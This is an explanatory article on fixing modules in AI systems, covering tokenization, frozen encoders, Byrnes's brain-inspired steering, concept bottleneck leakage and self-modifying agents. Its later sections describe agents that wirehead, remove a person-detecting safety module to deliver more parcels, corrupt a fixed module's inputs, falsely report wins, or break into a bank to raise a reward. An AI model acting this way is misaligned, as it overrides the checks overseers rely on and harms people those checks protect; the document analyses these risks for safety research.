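People can read through a tokenizer's vocabulary before the model runs. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) calls the units of the newer designs latent, because they appear only in the model's internal representation while the input and output remain bytes. People can still read the input and output, but they have to run the model on a sentence to see how it groups the bytes.

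The grouping can also depend on the preceding text. Pagnoni and colleagues observed that repetitive material, such as a series of multiple-choice questions, lowers uncertainty about the next byte, which makes the patches longer. The same words can therefore be divided into patches differently early and late in a text, even though the small model's weights don't change. To limit this, the team reset the small model's context at every new line. They also lowered the threshold from 0.6 to 0.1 after training, which improved the results but required more computing. Making this kind of segmentation static would require fixing the threshold and the reset rule as well as the weights.

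When a tokenizer is trained together with a language model, its units can change during training. *What Tokens are Learned when Tokenization is Optimized Jointly with Language Modeling?* (Vemula and Krishnamurthy, 2026) follows a model that learns to split words while it learns to predict text. After 2,200 training steps the model divided "reaping" into "rea" and "ping", and by step 2,950 into "reap" and "ing". By contrast, it divided one Tamil word as a linguist would at step 450, but had settled on a different division by step 7,150. Training changed the splits to improve prediction, and did not reward units that people would recognise.

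Vemula and Krishnamurthy also trained small H-Nets in 18 languages and compared the chunks with the meaningful parts of words. Agreement was below 0.1 in every language, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their models had only 2 to 3 million weights, so larger ones may behave differently. In Hwang and colleagues' pictures of a large English H-Net, the chunks look more sensible, with boundaries mostly at spaces and phrases such as "the backbone" kept together. But chunks like these would also score badly on this measure, because they contain one or more whole words.

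*Dynamic Chunking* judged its boundaries mainly by looking at examples. Neitemeier, Serra and colleagues (2026), in *SOMBRERO*, proposed a number instead,

B = average surprisal at the starts of chunks / average surprisal at all positions,

where surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the byte that actually followed. A value of 2 means that chunks begin where the next byte is twice as surprising as usual. The team also added a training term that pushes boundaries towards such places, so people do have some control over a learned segmentation. However, B measures whether the model spends its computing where prediction is hard. A model could have a high B with chunks that make no sense to a person.

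A network can form its own units even without built-in segmentation. Wang and colleagues had a byte model with no built-in grouping copy strings of English words. Even when they removed the spaces, the middle layers drew repeatedly on a few positions near the ends of the words. They then forced 7 of the model's 28 layers to work only with averages over short stretches of text. Performance stayed close to the original without retraining, whereas the same change badly damaged a tokenized model. The byte model had apparently learned to group text somewhat as a tokenizer does. A language model without a static tokenizer still has perceptual units, but they are in its trainable part and designers no longer choose them.

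### Frozen image encoders

Two well-known designs from 2022 kept their image encoders frozen. *LiT* (locked-image tuning), by Zhai and colleagues, started with an image encoder already trained on labelled pictures and froze it while a text encoder was trained to give each caption a code close to that of its picture. This worked better for recognising new categories by name than training both encoders together, probably because captions from the web are noisier than the labels. *Flamingo*, by Alayrac and colleagues at DeepMind, froze both an image encoder and a language model and trained only the new layers that connected them.

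Later systems often freeze the encoder for only part of training. For *Qwen2.5-VL* (2025), a version of Qwen2.5 that also processes images, the developers first trained the image encoder by itself and then together with the language model. They froze it for the last stages, so it was a static module while the rest of the model learned to follow instructions and give the answers people prefer.

*A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI* (Luthra, 2026) proposes separate pretrained encoders for images, sound and text, so that people can inspect, debug and replace each one independently. It doesn't propose freezing them, and its small experiment examines features inside a language model, so it doesn't test the claim about encoders. The reasoning part of the design also sends expectations back to the encoders, so if that part were trainable, it would still influence their outputs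 even with their weights frozen.

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) provides the best-known evidence in favour of freezing. Kumar and colleagues adapted pretrained image encoders to new tasks, either freezing the encoder and training only a final layer or training everything. On average, training everything gave higher accuracy on images like those in the training set but lower accuracy on images of a different kind, such as sketches when the training set consisted of photographs.

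A simplified version of their explanation fits the driverless car. Let the encoder compute z = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂, where x₁ is evidence of a person by day, x₂ is evidence of a person by night, and pretraining has set both a₁ and a₂ to 1. A new final layer multiplies z by v, which starts at 0, and the score should be 1 for a person. All the new training pictures show people by day, so x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. Gradient descent with small steps then gives these results:

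| | a₁ | a₂ | v | Person by day | Person by night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder frozen | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Everything trained | 1.27 | 1 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.79 |

When all the weights are trainable, training raises the daytime score by changing both a₁ and v. The weight for night pictures, a₂, never changes because no training picture uses it. But v has adapted to a larger a₁ and is now too small for a₂. A test on daytime pictures would not reveal this problem.

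Kumar and colleagues also found that the encoder need not stay frozen throughout training. They first trained the final layer with the encoder frozen, then trained the whole network. In the example, v would reach 1 in the first stage, leaving no error to distort the encoder in the second. On average, this two-stage method was more accurate on both kinds of image than either of the other methods. Their results also depend on a good encoder. If pretraining had set a₂ to 0, freezing the encoder would have left the system unable to detect anyone at night.

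### What an encoder discards

A tokenizer makes some facts hard for the network to use, but it doesn't destroy them. The number 29 always decodes to the letters h, a, r and m, and Wang and colleagues point out that reversible tokenization preserves the total information in a text. An image encoder usually can't be reversed, because it reduces millions of pixel values to a much smaller code, and different pictures can end up with the same code.

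The data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, states what follows. Let V be a fact about the scene, X the picture, Z = g(X) the encoder's code, and Y anything that the rest of the system computes from Z. If the system has no other source of information about the scene, then

I(V; Y) ≤ I(V; Z) ≤ I(V; X),

where I is the mutual information that Armstrong used to define a symbol. In words, processing can lose or rearrange information about the scene but can never add any. With a reversible tokenizer, the code contains as much information as the text, so the second sign becomes an equals sign.

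Suppose that half of a set of pictures show a person lying on the road and the other half show a coat. If a frozen encoder gives all the pictures the same code, it discards the one bit of information that distinguishes the person from the coat, and no later module can do better than guess. *LLM Capability Limits* (Liu, 2026) proves this for any system, not only for images. If an interface φ maps two inputs to the same code, φ(x) = φ(x′), every later computation responds to both in the same way. When the two inputs occur equally often and need opposite answers, no later computation can have an accuracy above one half.

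Liu concludes that further reasoning can only reorganise the distinctions a system already has, whereas a new observation or a tool that returns new evidence can supply a missing one. This matters for models that reason at length before answering. In the car example, a second camera might separate the person from the coat, but a better planner or longer deliberation would not. An interpretation module with a perfect concept of harm would also fail, because its input would not show that anyone was there.

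Exact collisions are rare, but near-collisions are common enough to cause errors. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong and colleagues (2024) looked for pairs of pictures to which CLIP, a widely used image encoder, gives nearly the same code, although another encoder clearly separates them. They wrote questions about the visible differences, such as which way an animal is facing, and gave a model credit only if it answered correctly for both pictures in a pair. People got almost every pair right. Several open models scored no better than the 25% expected from guessing between two answers, and the best commercial models at the time failed on more than half of the pairs. The models tested date from 2023 and early 2024, so these scores don't show how later systems would do, especially ones that train their encoders further.

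Liu's theorem does not cover near-collisions, because the small difference between the codes may still carry the information. A trainable part may therefore learn to recover a distinction that earlier readers missed. Two codes of length 1 with a cosine of 0.95 are about 0.32 apart, and the car's reader could give them scores that differ by at most that amount. Larger weights would widen the gap between the scores, but would also amplify any noise in the codes.

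An experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that this can happen. They built systems in the style of LLaVA, a 2023 design that connects an image encoder to a language model, and replaced the tokenized language model with a byte model. At 3 billion weights, the score on a test of reading text in pictures rose from 34.7 to 42.4 per cent. The byte models did about as well as the tokenized ones on general questions about images. If the encoder was the same in both versions, its codes contained information about the text in the pictures, and the tokenized model did not use it. A wrong answer therefore doesn't prove that the encoder discarded the relevant fact. A designer could check by training a small classifier on the frozen codes and testing whether it can separate the cases.

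If the distinction really is missing, the designer can retrain the encoder or add another source of information. Tong and colleagues added a source by combining CLIP's features with those of the encoder that could separate the pairs, and the combined system did better on their test. Both encoders can stay frozen, but the parts that read the codes have to learn to use the new encoder's output.

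## Fixing interpretation with built-in evaluators and concept layers

An interpretation module is awkward to fix in advance because the network has not yet learned the codes the module must read. In the car example, the designer froze the module after the network had learned to represent people as (1, 0). An evaluator that guides learning from the start has no such code to read. A designer could give the evaluator simple senses of its own and let it train the rest, or let it recognise concepts by how they relate to one another. People could also agree on a list of concepts and train the network to report them.

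### A fixed teacher with crude senses

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, thinks the brain already contains a largely fixed evaluator. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* summarises his model, which divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and the amygdala, starts with random connections and makes up more than 90 per cent of the human brain. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, contains circuits that genes specify. It supplies innate drives, such as the badness of pain, which act like reward in reinforcement learning.

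In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes asks how genes can attach a reaction to a concept a person hasn't learned yet. He describes the cortex as a store of unlabelled entries such as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823". Genes can't wire a fear circuit to the entry for spiders, because nothing determines in advance which neurons will hold it.

His answer starts with a second, cruder visual system in the brainstem, which reacts to simple patterns of shape and movement. It fires when something skitters across the floor. It also fires for centipedes, and it misses an odd-looking spider that sits still. When it fires, it makes the person jittery and sends a training signal, s = 1, to a small learning circuit that Byrnes calls a short-term predictor. This circuit receives the cortex's code z and learns to predict the signal. In a simple version, with trainable weights v and step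 size η,

v ← v + η(s − v · z)z.

Suppose the three entries of z stand for a spider, a web and a song in the person's head, and the weights v start at zero. If all three are present when the brainstem reacts, then z = (1, 1, 1), and with η = ½ the weights become (½, ½, ½). The song alone would then make the person half as nervous as the spider did. Byrnes thinks the brainstem prevents this by forcing attention onto what the eyes see. The song drops out, so z becomes (1, 1, 0) and the weights become (½, ½, 0), which means a web causes some alarm but the song causes none. He also suggests that the predictor doesn't learn while a person is only imagining things.

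The predictor can later trigger the reaction by itself, for instance when somebody mentions a spider behind the door. The brainstem circuit has only labelled certain moments, and the learning subsystem has learned what they had in common. The circuit still has no concept of a spider, a web or a sentence.

In the terms used for the driverless car, the crude sensor is a static teacher and the predictor is a trainable reader. If the cortex changes how it represents spiders, as the car's encoder did for people, the predictor will make errors the next time a spider appears, and it can relearn. This protects against drift better than a frozen reader does, as long as the crude sensor keeps responding to the right things.

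Byrnes's account of imprinting in geese describes a predictor that stops receiving a training signal. A gosling learns to follow a large object, normally its mother, that it sees between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching. Byrnes proposes that a simple detector in the brainstem trains a "mother" predictor during those hours and that its error signal then drops to zero permanently, which makes the predictor a static module. If the gosling's other representations keep changing, the predictor may gradually stop recognizing the mother. Byrnes accepts this possibility and doubts it has a direct remedy, because the system has no independent source of truth. A predictor that retrained itself on its own confident judgments might keep recognizing the mother, or it might start reacting to noise.

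### From spiders to other people's feelings

Social concepts are harder, because no pattern of blobs corresponds to being admired. Byrnes suggests that the brainstem detects faces, voices and other signs of people, and that predictors extend this to thoughts about a person. At such moments, attention briefly turns away from the state of one's own body, so the steering subsystem can attribute any feeling the cortex represents to the other person. A fixed circuit could respond to this signal with, for example, pleasure when someone one likes is happy, regardless of the reason for their happiness.

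Byrnes is very confident about the crude detectors and the predictors, and fairly confident about the mechanism for reading feelings. He calls his accounts of particular social instincts speculative and oversimplified at best. Nobody has yet tested these hypotheses about the brain as a way to control an AI system.

The safety proposal concerns AI systems that might one day learn as the brain does. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* argues that such systems would have explicit reward functions, and that alignment would depend heavily on how those functions are designed. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with broad, human-like abilities. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes asks which rewards could produce agents that don't pursue power ruthlessly. He regards human social instincts as apparent proof that such rewards exist, and wants researchers to find out how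 these instincts work. Like the organs that Lin and colleagues propose, such rewards would give a system something to care about before it had learned any words.

The existence of kind people is limited evidence, though. Byrnes himself points to sociopaths, who can answer questions about honour and justice correctly without being moved by either. A system could therefore understand concepts correctly but still evaluate them wrongly, and a module that fixed only the meanings would not help.

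He also considers it easy to choose a bad reward. A company could reward an agent whenever its bank balance rises, and this might work well until the agent became able to borrow the money or break into the bank's website. Making the reward static would not help, because the agent would be responding to the signal it was given. Writers on alignment call this a failure of outer alignment, in which the reward differs from what the designers want. In a failure of inner alignment, the reward is right but the agent learns to want something else. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes writes that nobody, including him, knows how to solve the alignment problem.

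One alternative to writing a reward might be to have the system work out what a person wants and then want the same. Byrnes discusses this idea in connection with *We need a field of Reward Function Design* and lists several difficulties. Somebody would have to find which variables in an unlabelled, learned world model represent a human or human values, if any do. Genes face the same obstacle with spiders. The system might also wirehead, meaning it would act on the reward signal itself instead of on the things the signal is supposed to track.

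### What else safety research might take from the brain

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) reviews eight ways neuroscience might make AI safer. The one closest to Byrnes's programme is to infer the brain's loss and reward functions, partly by working backwards from behaviour and partly by comparing species. Another is to recreate the evolutionary conditions that produced such constraints, in the hope that an AI system would develop similar guardrails.

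Researchers could also model the brain's sensory systems and build whatever makes them robust into artificial ones, which would address perception but not evaluation. They could fine-tune AI systems on brain recordings so that people and machines represent things alike, much as Lin and colleagues hope to do. Other proposals involve simulating brains in bodies, simulating them in biophysical detail, scaling up models of human thinking, and using the methods of neuroscience to inspect artificial networks. None of these proposals requires a static module. For instance, later training could make the representations of a system fine-tuned on brain recordings less like those of people.

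In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes complains that almost nobody in this area studies the reward function itself, and that most work is about how rewards change the parts that learn. The review's list partly supports his complaint, since only one of its eight entries is directly about loss and reward functions.

Mineault and colleagues call many of the proposals embryonic and note that they often appear only in white papers, blog posts and short presentations. They also ask whether humans are a safe model, given war, prejudice and how easily people can be manipulated. They recommend copying only selected properties, such as robust perception and the capacity to cooperate. This is harder than copying a brain would be, because the designer has to decide which human evaluations to build in and understand them well enough to separate them from the others.

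### Recognising a concept by its relations

Byrnes's steering subsystem needs at least a rough sensor for whatever it teaches. In *The Ungrounded Alignment Problem*, Pickett, Nain and colleagues (2024) ask how to build in a response to a concept without such a sensor, when the designer doesn't know what form the input will take. They mention a beaver raised in a house from infancy that built a dam out of household objects. A circuit that recognised branches and mud by sight would have been useless there.

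They tested a much simpler case. A network receives a stream of images, each of which stands for a letter of English text, in a "font" the designer has never seen. Nobody tells the network which letter an image shows, or even which images show the same letter, but it must signal whenever the images spell the nonsense word "fnord".

Letter frequencies alone are not enough to tell apart letters such as h and l, which are almost equally common. Letter pairs provide more information. In English, for example, h follows t about 14 per cent of the time. Pickett and colleagues therefore give the system a fixed table, Bi(y | x), of how often each letter y follows each letter x.

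An invented language with three letters shows why this can work. In this language, a is always followed by b, while b and c are each followed by a half the time and by c half the time. All three letters are equally common, so frequency can't distinguish them. But someone who knows these rules can still identify the letters in a text that replaces them with squares, triangles and circles. If only circles appear twice in a row, the circle must be c. If a triangle follows every square, the square must be a and the triangle b.

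The real task is harder, because two people's handwritten z's may look less alike than an a and an o. The network has to learn which images belong together and what to call them at the same time. Let eᵢⱼ be the probability that the trainable encoder gives to letter j for image i. From its reading of the image before, the table makes a separate prediction,

dᵢⱼ = Σₓ Bi(j | x) eᵢ₋₁,ₓ.

Training makes the two agree by minimising

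L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ Σⱼ dᵢⱼ eᵢⱼ / Σₖ eₖⱼ ],

where N is the number of images in the batch. The expression in square brackets has a simple meaning. Draw a letter from the table's prediction, then draw an image from those that the encoder reads as that letter. The expression is the probability of drawing the image that actually came next.

In a batch of 900 images in the invented language, with 300 of each letter, this probability is 1 in 300 after an a and 1 in 600 after a b or a c if the encoder reads every image correctly. If the encoder gives every image the same reading, the probability falls to 1 in 900, so the network can't succeed by ignoring its input. If the encoder confuses a with b, the table will predict a square after every triangle and give any circle that follows a triangle a probability of zero.

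Pickett and colleagues trained a small network on about two million letters of Wikipedia text, using two fonts made of images. One font used handwritten characters with their pixels scrambled so that the network could not rely on knowledge of shapes. The other used photographs, such as an apple for a, a bed for f and a bus for n. After training, a fixed detector added the log-probabilities of f, n, o, r and d over five consecutive images and fired if the total passed a threshold.

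| Information available in training | "Fnord", handwriting | "Fnord", photographs | Single letters, handwriting | Single letters, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter pairs | 99.9% | 85.5% | 82.1% | 23–24% |
| Letter frequencies only | 64.1% | 56.1% | 4.5% | 4.7% |
| Correct labels | – | – | 82.3% | 33.4% |
| None (guessing) | 50% | 50% | 3.8% | 3.8% |

On handwriting, the method identified letters almost as well as the same network trained with labels. It also averaged 99.1 per cent on 2,000 other trigger strings, some of which never occurred in the training text. This solves the problem of the unknown code, at least on a small scale, because the encoder learns from scratch to use the same code as the static table and detector.

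The accuracy figures for "fnord" come from a test in which half of the sequences were the trigger, and the designers used this proportion to set the threshold. A dangerous situation would normally be much rarer. If a detector gave a false alarm on one ordinary sequence in a thousand, it would give about 1,000 false alarms in a million sequences. A stricter threshold would reduce these but miss more real cases.

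Most training runs also got stuck on a wrong matching of images to letters. Pickett and colleagues did 64 runs and kept the one with the lowest error. They could pick it without labels because wrong matchings fitted the table visibly worse.

### From letters to moral concepts

The alphabet has only 26 letters, and everyone agrees on what they are. Pickett and colleagues point out that a pair table for a vocabulary of 30,000 words would have nearly a billion entries, and they ask whether a pretrained language model could replace the table. The designer would then have to freeze that model, and the built-in knowledge would include whatever the model had learned about harm, whether or not it was correct.

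*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* suggests that the structure shared by separately learned representations, which line up even without matched examples, could solve the symbol grounding problem. If so, relations might identify far more than letters. But a moral evaluator would need them to identify particular concepts correctly, and some moral concepts have very similar relations to other concepts. "Help" and "harm" both describe what one person does to another, and they occur in many of the same sentences. A matching that swapped them could preserve much of the structure but reverse the evaluation.

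The method also learns common things first. In one run on the photographs, the encoder began with e and had learned 12 letters after 7,400 steps. Mistakes about rare letters add little to its total error. The situations in which a moral rule matters most are often rare, so a similar method could match ordinary concepts well and still handle these situations badly.

Pickett and colleagues assume that the relations in the table stay the same between design and use. They took the table and the training text from the same source and left other sources to future work. Relations among letters are fairly stable, but those among moral concepts differ between communities and change over time. A system with a table from one community might learn another community's language by fitting it to the wrong relations.

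The experiment also tests only detection. *Building Innate Knowledge into Modality-Agnostic AI Systems* (Nain and Pickett, 2024) presents the method as a step towards built-in drives and values, and suggests attaching a reward to the detector. In the experiment, the encoder learned only to agree with the table. If the reward also trained the encoder, it might learn to read other letters as "fnord". A designer could block the reward signal from reaching the encoder, as described for the small network, or keep training the encoder against the table so that such misreadings were still penalized.

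### Making every decision pass through named concepts

Concept bottleneck models avoid the matching problem by using labels. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older design in which a network first predicts concepts that people have named and then makes its decision from those predictions alone:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ).

Here x is the input, ĉ is a list of concept scores and ŷ is the decision. Koh and colleagues wanted models that experts could question and correct. They don't propose the design as a constraint on systems that keep learning, and they don't require either part to stay frozen.

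One of their tasks was to grade arthritis from X-rays of the knee. Suppose, for a small example, that f computes

severity = 2 × (narrowed joint) + 1 × (bone spur),

and that g reports both concepts as 1. The severity is 3. If a radiologist sees that the supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can set that score to 0, and the severity falls to 2. In an ordinary network, she would have no such number to change.

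Koh and colleagues trained the two parts in three ways. In independent training, g learns to predict the concepts and f learns to decide from the correct concept labels. In sequential training, g learns first and f then learns from g's predictions. In joint training, both learn together by minimising

Σ [ L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ) ],

where L_Y is the error in the decision, L_C is the error in a concept, and λ determines how much the concepts count. With λ near zero, the result is an ordinary network whose middle layer need not match any concept.

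The experiments used about 36,000 knee X-rays labelled with ten clinical concepts, and about 11,800 photographs of 200 bird species labelled with 112 attributes such as wing colour. The table compares the bottleneck models with an ordinary network and with a "multitask" network, which predicts the concepts as a side task but doesn't base its decision on them.

| Model | Wrong bird species | Wrong bird concepts | Error in knee grade |
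|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% | 0.418 |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% | 0.418 |
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 9.3% (extracted afterwards) | 0.441 |
| Multitask | 16.2% | – | 0.425 |

The bottleneck did not raise the error on the knee task. The ten concepts were those radiologists use to decide the grade, so they contained nearly all the relevant information. On the bird task, the bottleneck raised the error by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. The multitask network did best there, but correcting its concepts has no effect on its decision.

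### How information leaks through a concept

A bottleneck constrains decisions only if each score contains nothing except its concept. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) uses "red" as an example of a concept that can help tell an apple from a pear. Suppose we add cherries, all the apples and cherries are red, all the pears are green, and each fruit is equally common. If "red" is the only concept and its score contains nothing else, no model can beat two-thirds accuracy, because it has to guess between apples and cherries.

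Joint training can get round this. If g gives apples a score of 0.80 for "red" and cherries 0.95, both count as red, so the concept is right every time. But f can learn to call anything above 0.9 a cherry, and the model now gets every fruit right. Researchers call this concept leakage. One can measure it as

leakage = I(y; ĉ | c),

the information that the scores carry about the answer beyond what the true concepts carry. In this example, the score gives one extra bit for each red fruit and none for pears, so the average is two-thirds of a bit.

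The trick lowers the network's training error. By the usual measure, guessing between apples and cherries gives an error of ln 2, or about 0.69. Giving an apple 0.80 for "red" instead of 1 adds only 0.22, and Koh and colleagues' joint bird model multiplies such concept errors by λ = 0.01. With that weight, the network can remove an error of 0.69 by adding one of about 0.002.

Leakage also makes user corrections unreliable. Suppose a user sees that the apple is red and raises its "red" score from 0.80 to 1. The model then changes its answer to "cherry". The correction was accurate, but it made the answer wrong because f was using the score as a code in which 1 does not simply mean "red". As with "punk" in the translation experiment, the two trained parts use a code that an outsider doesn't know.

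*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) makes the objection in its title. In the models it describes, each concept has an internal number zⱼ and a score σ(zⱼ). Values of 4 and 8 for zⱼ give scores of 0.98 and 0.9997, which are practically the same prediction that the concept is present. But in the sequential and joint models of Koh and colleagues, f receives zⱼ instead of the score, so the difference between 4 and 8 remains large.

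In Koh and colleagues' results, joint training reduced the errors on bird species from 24.3 to 19.9 per cent, while the errors on concepts hardly changed. They say that the jointly trained model may modify the concepts to improve its decisions. Leakage could produce this pattern, but g may also have become more accurate on the concepts that matter most for telling species apart and less accurate on the others.

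Even without leakage, a correct concept score may not reflect the feature it is named after. To clean up noisy labels, Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same attributes. If most crows in the data had black wings, they labelled every crow black-winged, even when its wings were out of sight. A network can do well on such labels by recognising a crow and then listing the attributes of crows, instead of inferring the species from the attributes as intended. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) examined which parts of the input influence learned concepts and found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. Concept accuracy on a test set therefore can't establish that a concept depends on the right features.

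### Closing the leak

Independent training removes the training pressure to leak. The part that decides, f, is never trained on g's scores, so it can't learn a private code, and g is never trained on errors in the decision. On the birds, the error was 24.0 per cent, compared with 19.9 per cent for joint training. Independent training also suits a static module because people can build, check and freeze f before training g.

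A designer could also round each score to 0 or 1, which would make 0.80 and 0.95 identical in the fruit example. With many concepts, however, a network could still send information by reporting some of them wrongly. The joint bird model's 3.1 per cent error rate amounts to about three or four wrong concepts per photograph, and nothing prevents those errors from following a useful pattern.

Rounding also makes training harder, because gradient descent needs small changes in the weights to produce small changes in the error. Graf and Emami (2024), in *Three Pathways to Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Interpretable Model and Policy Networks*, ran into the same conflict when they built logical rules into networks that control heating in buildings. They conclude, "the more learnable, the less interpretable". In one of their illustrations, a rule starts as "cold AND rainy", but training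 makes the AND ignore its second input, so the rule comes to mean "cold" while the diagram still shows "cold AND rainy".

Another remedy is to add a term to the training error that penalises whatever zⱼ reveals about the input beyond its own concept, I(x; zⱼ | cⱼ). The penalty discourages leakage but doesn't rule it out, so the outcome depends on how heavily the designer weights it. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026) addresses a different weakness, which is that it is hard to tell what a concept has come to mean. It ties concepts to prototypes so that people can verify the match.

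Some designers instead let extra information through deliberately. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes an approach that passes information not captured by the concepts through the bottleneck itself. This can help when the list of concepts is incomplete, but it gives up the guarantee that the named concepts explain the decision. The paper also reviews methods that account for correlations between concepts, so that a user who corrects one doesn't have to correct all the related ones by hand. Other methods it covers turn a layer of a finished network into a concept layer using only a small set of labelled examples, which would let a designer add named concepts to a model without retraining it from scratch.

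### Who chooses the concepts, and what happens when they are wrong

The designs fix different things, and this affects who has to get them right.

| Design | What people fix in advance | What learns | Where the concepts come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering subsystem | Crude detectors and rewards | Concepts, predictors and plans | The system's own experience |
| Letter-pair method | Relations, trigger and detector | The encoder | A body of text and the designer |
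| Concept bottleneck | A list of names and the route to the decision | The concept scores, and usually the decision rule | Experts and the people who label examples |

In an AI system with a steering subsystem, whoever writes the reward has most of the power, and outsiders may struggle to see what that person has chosen. A reward for a rising bank balance is easy to read, but its consequences depend on what the system later learns to do. If the reward is wrong, the system will get better at pursuing the wrong thing as it learns, and correcting a single decision won't change that.

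A wrong table in the letter-pair method would train the encoder to misread its input from the start. A bad fit between table and input would give some warning, since the error would stay high. But if the designer chose the wrong trigger, everything could fit and the detector would respond reliably to the wrong thing.

Concept bottlenecks make it easier to disagree with a model, because their concepts are listed in plain words. A doctor can object that the list leaves out something important, and a user can correct a score in a particular case. Correcting scores works only while someone is checking them, which is more realistic for an X-ray than for an agent that makes thousands of decisions an hour. It also requires the user to know better than the model.

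Missing concepts are a harder problem. Suppose designers divide harm into broken bones, burns and bleeding, and forget poisoning. With a strict bottleneck, the system can't take poisoning into account however much it learns, because none of the scores includes information about it. With a leaky one, training may hide signs of poisoning in the score for bleeding, and the system may behave well in tests that include poisoned people. The designers would then have no reason to notice the gap in their list. If they later froze the decision rule and retrained the part that computes the scores, the hidden signal could disappear while the scores for the named concepts stayed as accurate as before.

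## Keeping a module fixed in a system that modifies itself

In the experiments described so far, people decided what to freeze, and only people could unfreeze it. A system that can edit its own code, retrain its own weights or help build its successor could also unfreeze a module, bypass it or leave it out. Whether it would do so depends on what it can access and what it would gain. Theorists studied such incentives long before language models could rewrite their own software.

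### A machine that proves its changes

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that can rewrite all of its own software. It starts with an ordinary problem solver, a utility function u, and a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its own code and what its designers know about the environment. A further routine, the proof searcher, looks for a rewrite together with a proof that

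u(make this rewrite now) > u(keep searching).

When the machine finds a proof that a rewrite is worth making, it makes the rewrite, which may replace anything in the program, including the proof searcher. The proof must show that rewriting now is better than continuing to search, counting every better rewrite the search might still find, so the machine doesn't make a rewrite that brings a small gain when waiting is worth more. The proof must also account for later changes the rewritten program will make. The machine can even replace its utility function, but only if the new one is provably better according to the old one.

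Suppose such a machine controls a warehouse robot with a static module that detects people. The robot delivers 100 parcels a day with the module and 110 without it, because the checks take time. If u counts only parcels and the machine can prove these figures, it will delete the module. Now suppose that u also subtracts 1,000 for each injury, and that the module prevents one injury every ten days. Then u averages 110 − 0.1 × 1,000 = 10 a day without the module and 100 with it, so the machine keeps the module. But it would still swap the module for any detector it could prove to be faster and equally reliable. In general, the machine keeps the module only until it can prove that removing or replacing it would increase u.

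A static module also conflicts with the theory. Schmidhuber's proof that each rewrite is the best available depends on there being "no unmodifiable software at all". His machine does have some fixed parts in hardware, such as the clock and the variable that receives outside input, which rewrites can't overwrite. A designer could also put a module in hardware and describe it in the axioms, and the machine would look for the best rewrites that leave it in place. But the module might still be lost, because Schmidhuber allows for a machine that spends ten years of a hundred-year life building itself faster hardware if it can prove that doing so is worthwhile, and the new hardware wouldn't have to contain the module.

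### Agents that would keep their own goals

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, asked which agents would want to change their goals if they could. In one version of their model, every action has two parts, a move in the world and a choice of the utility function that the agent will use from the next step on. The agent can make any change at any time. What it chooses depends on how it adds up the future. Let h₁, h₂ and so on be the history up to each step, and let γ, a number between 0 and 1, make later steps count for less. A hedonistic agent maximises the expected value of

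u₂(h₁) + γu₃(h₂) + γ²u₄(h₃) + …,

so it judges each step by the utility function that it will have by then. Ignorant and realistic agents judge everything by the function they have now:

u₁(h₁) + γu₁(h₂) + γ²u₁(h₃) + ….

An ignorant agent assumes that it will keep choosing actions the way it does now, however it modifies itself, while a realistic agent predicts what its modified self would do.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a chess program that submits its moves as text and receives rewards between 0 and 1. A bug lets it submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. To put numbers on the example, suppose normal play earns ½ per move, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the program can make one more normal move while it sends the command. Afterwards it stops trying to win and earns no more reward from chess.

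| Agent | Value of playing on | Value of sending the command | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Sends it |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 5 | 0.5 | Refuses |

Everitt and colleagues prove the general versions of these results. For a hedonistic agent, switching to a utility function that is always satisfied is an optimal policy. An ignorant agent has no reason to avoid changes that damage it. A realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will only change itself into versions that do equally well by the original utility function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had reached a similar conclusion for agents that modify themselves only when doing so brings a strict gain. The proof by Everitt and colleagues also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily.

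If a static interpretation module computes u₁, a realistic agent has its own reason to preserve what the module computes. It has no reason to preserve the exact weights, so it might install faster code that computes the same function, and a hash check would flag this as a change. The theorem also doesn't protect the module's input, so the agent in the small network might preserve h but corrupt what reaches it. Everitt and colleagues point out that the realistic chess player might still tamper with the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened.

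The result also assumes that the agent has an explicit utility function and a correct forecast of what each change would do. A language model trained on text and human ratings has neither in any obvious form, so the theorem is more a description of a design to aim for than of current systems.

### What working systems leave fixed

Builders of working systems have replaced proof with testing. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started with a coding agent made of a frozen language model and some Python code. In each of 80 rounds, a program picked an earlier version of the agent, favouring versions with high scores and few descendants. That version analysed logs of its own test results, proposed a new feature and added it to its own code. The program then tested the new version and kept it if it could still edit code, even if its score had dropped.

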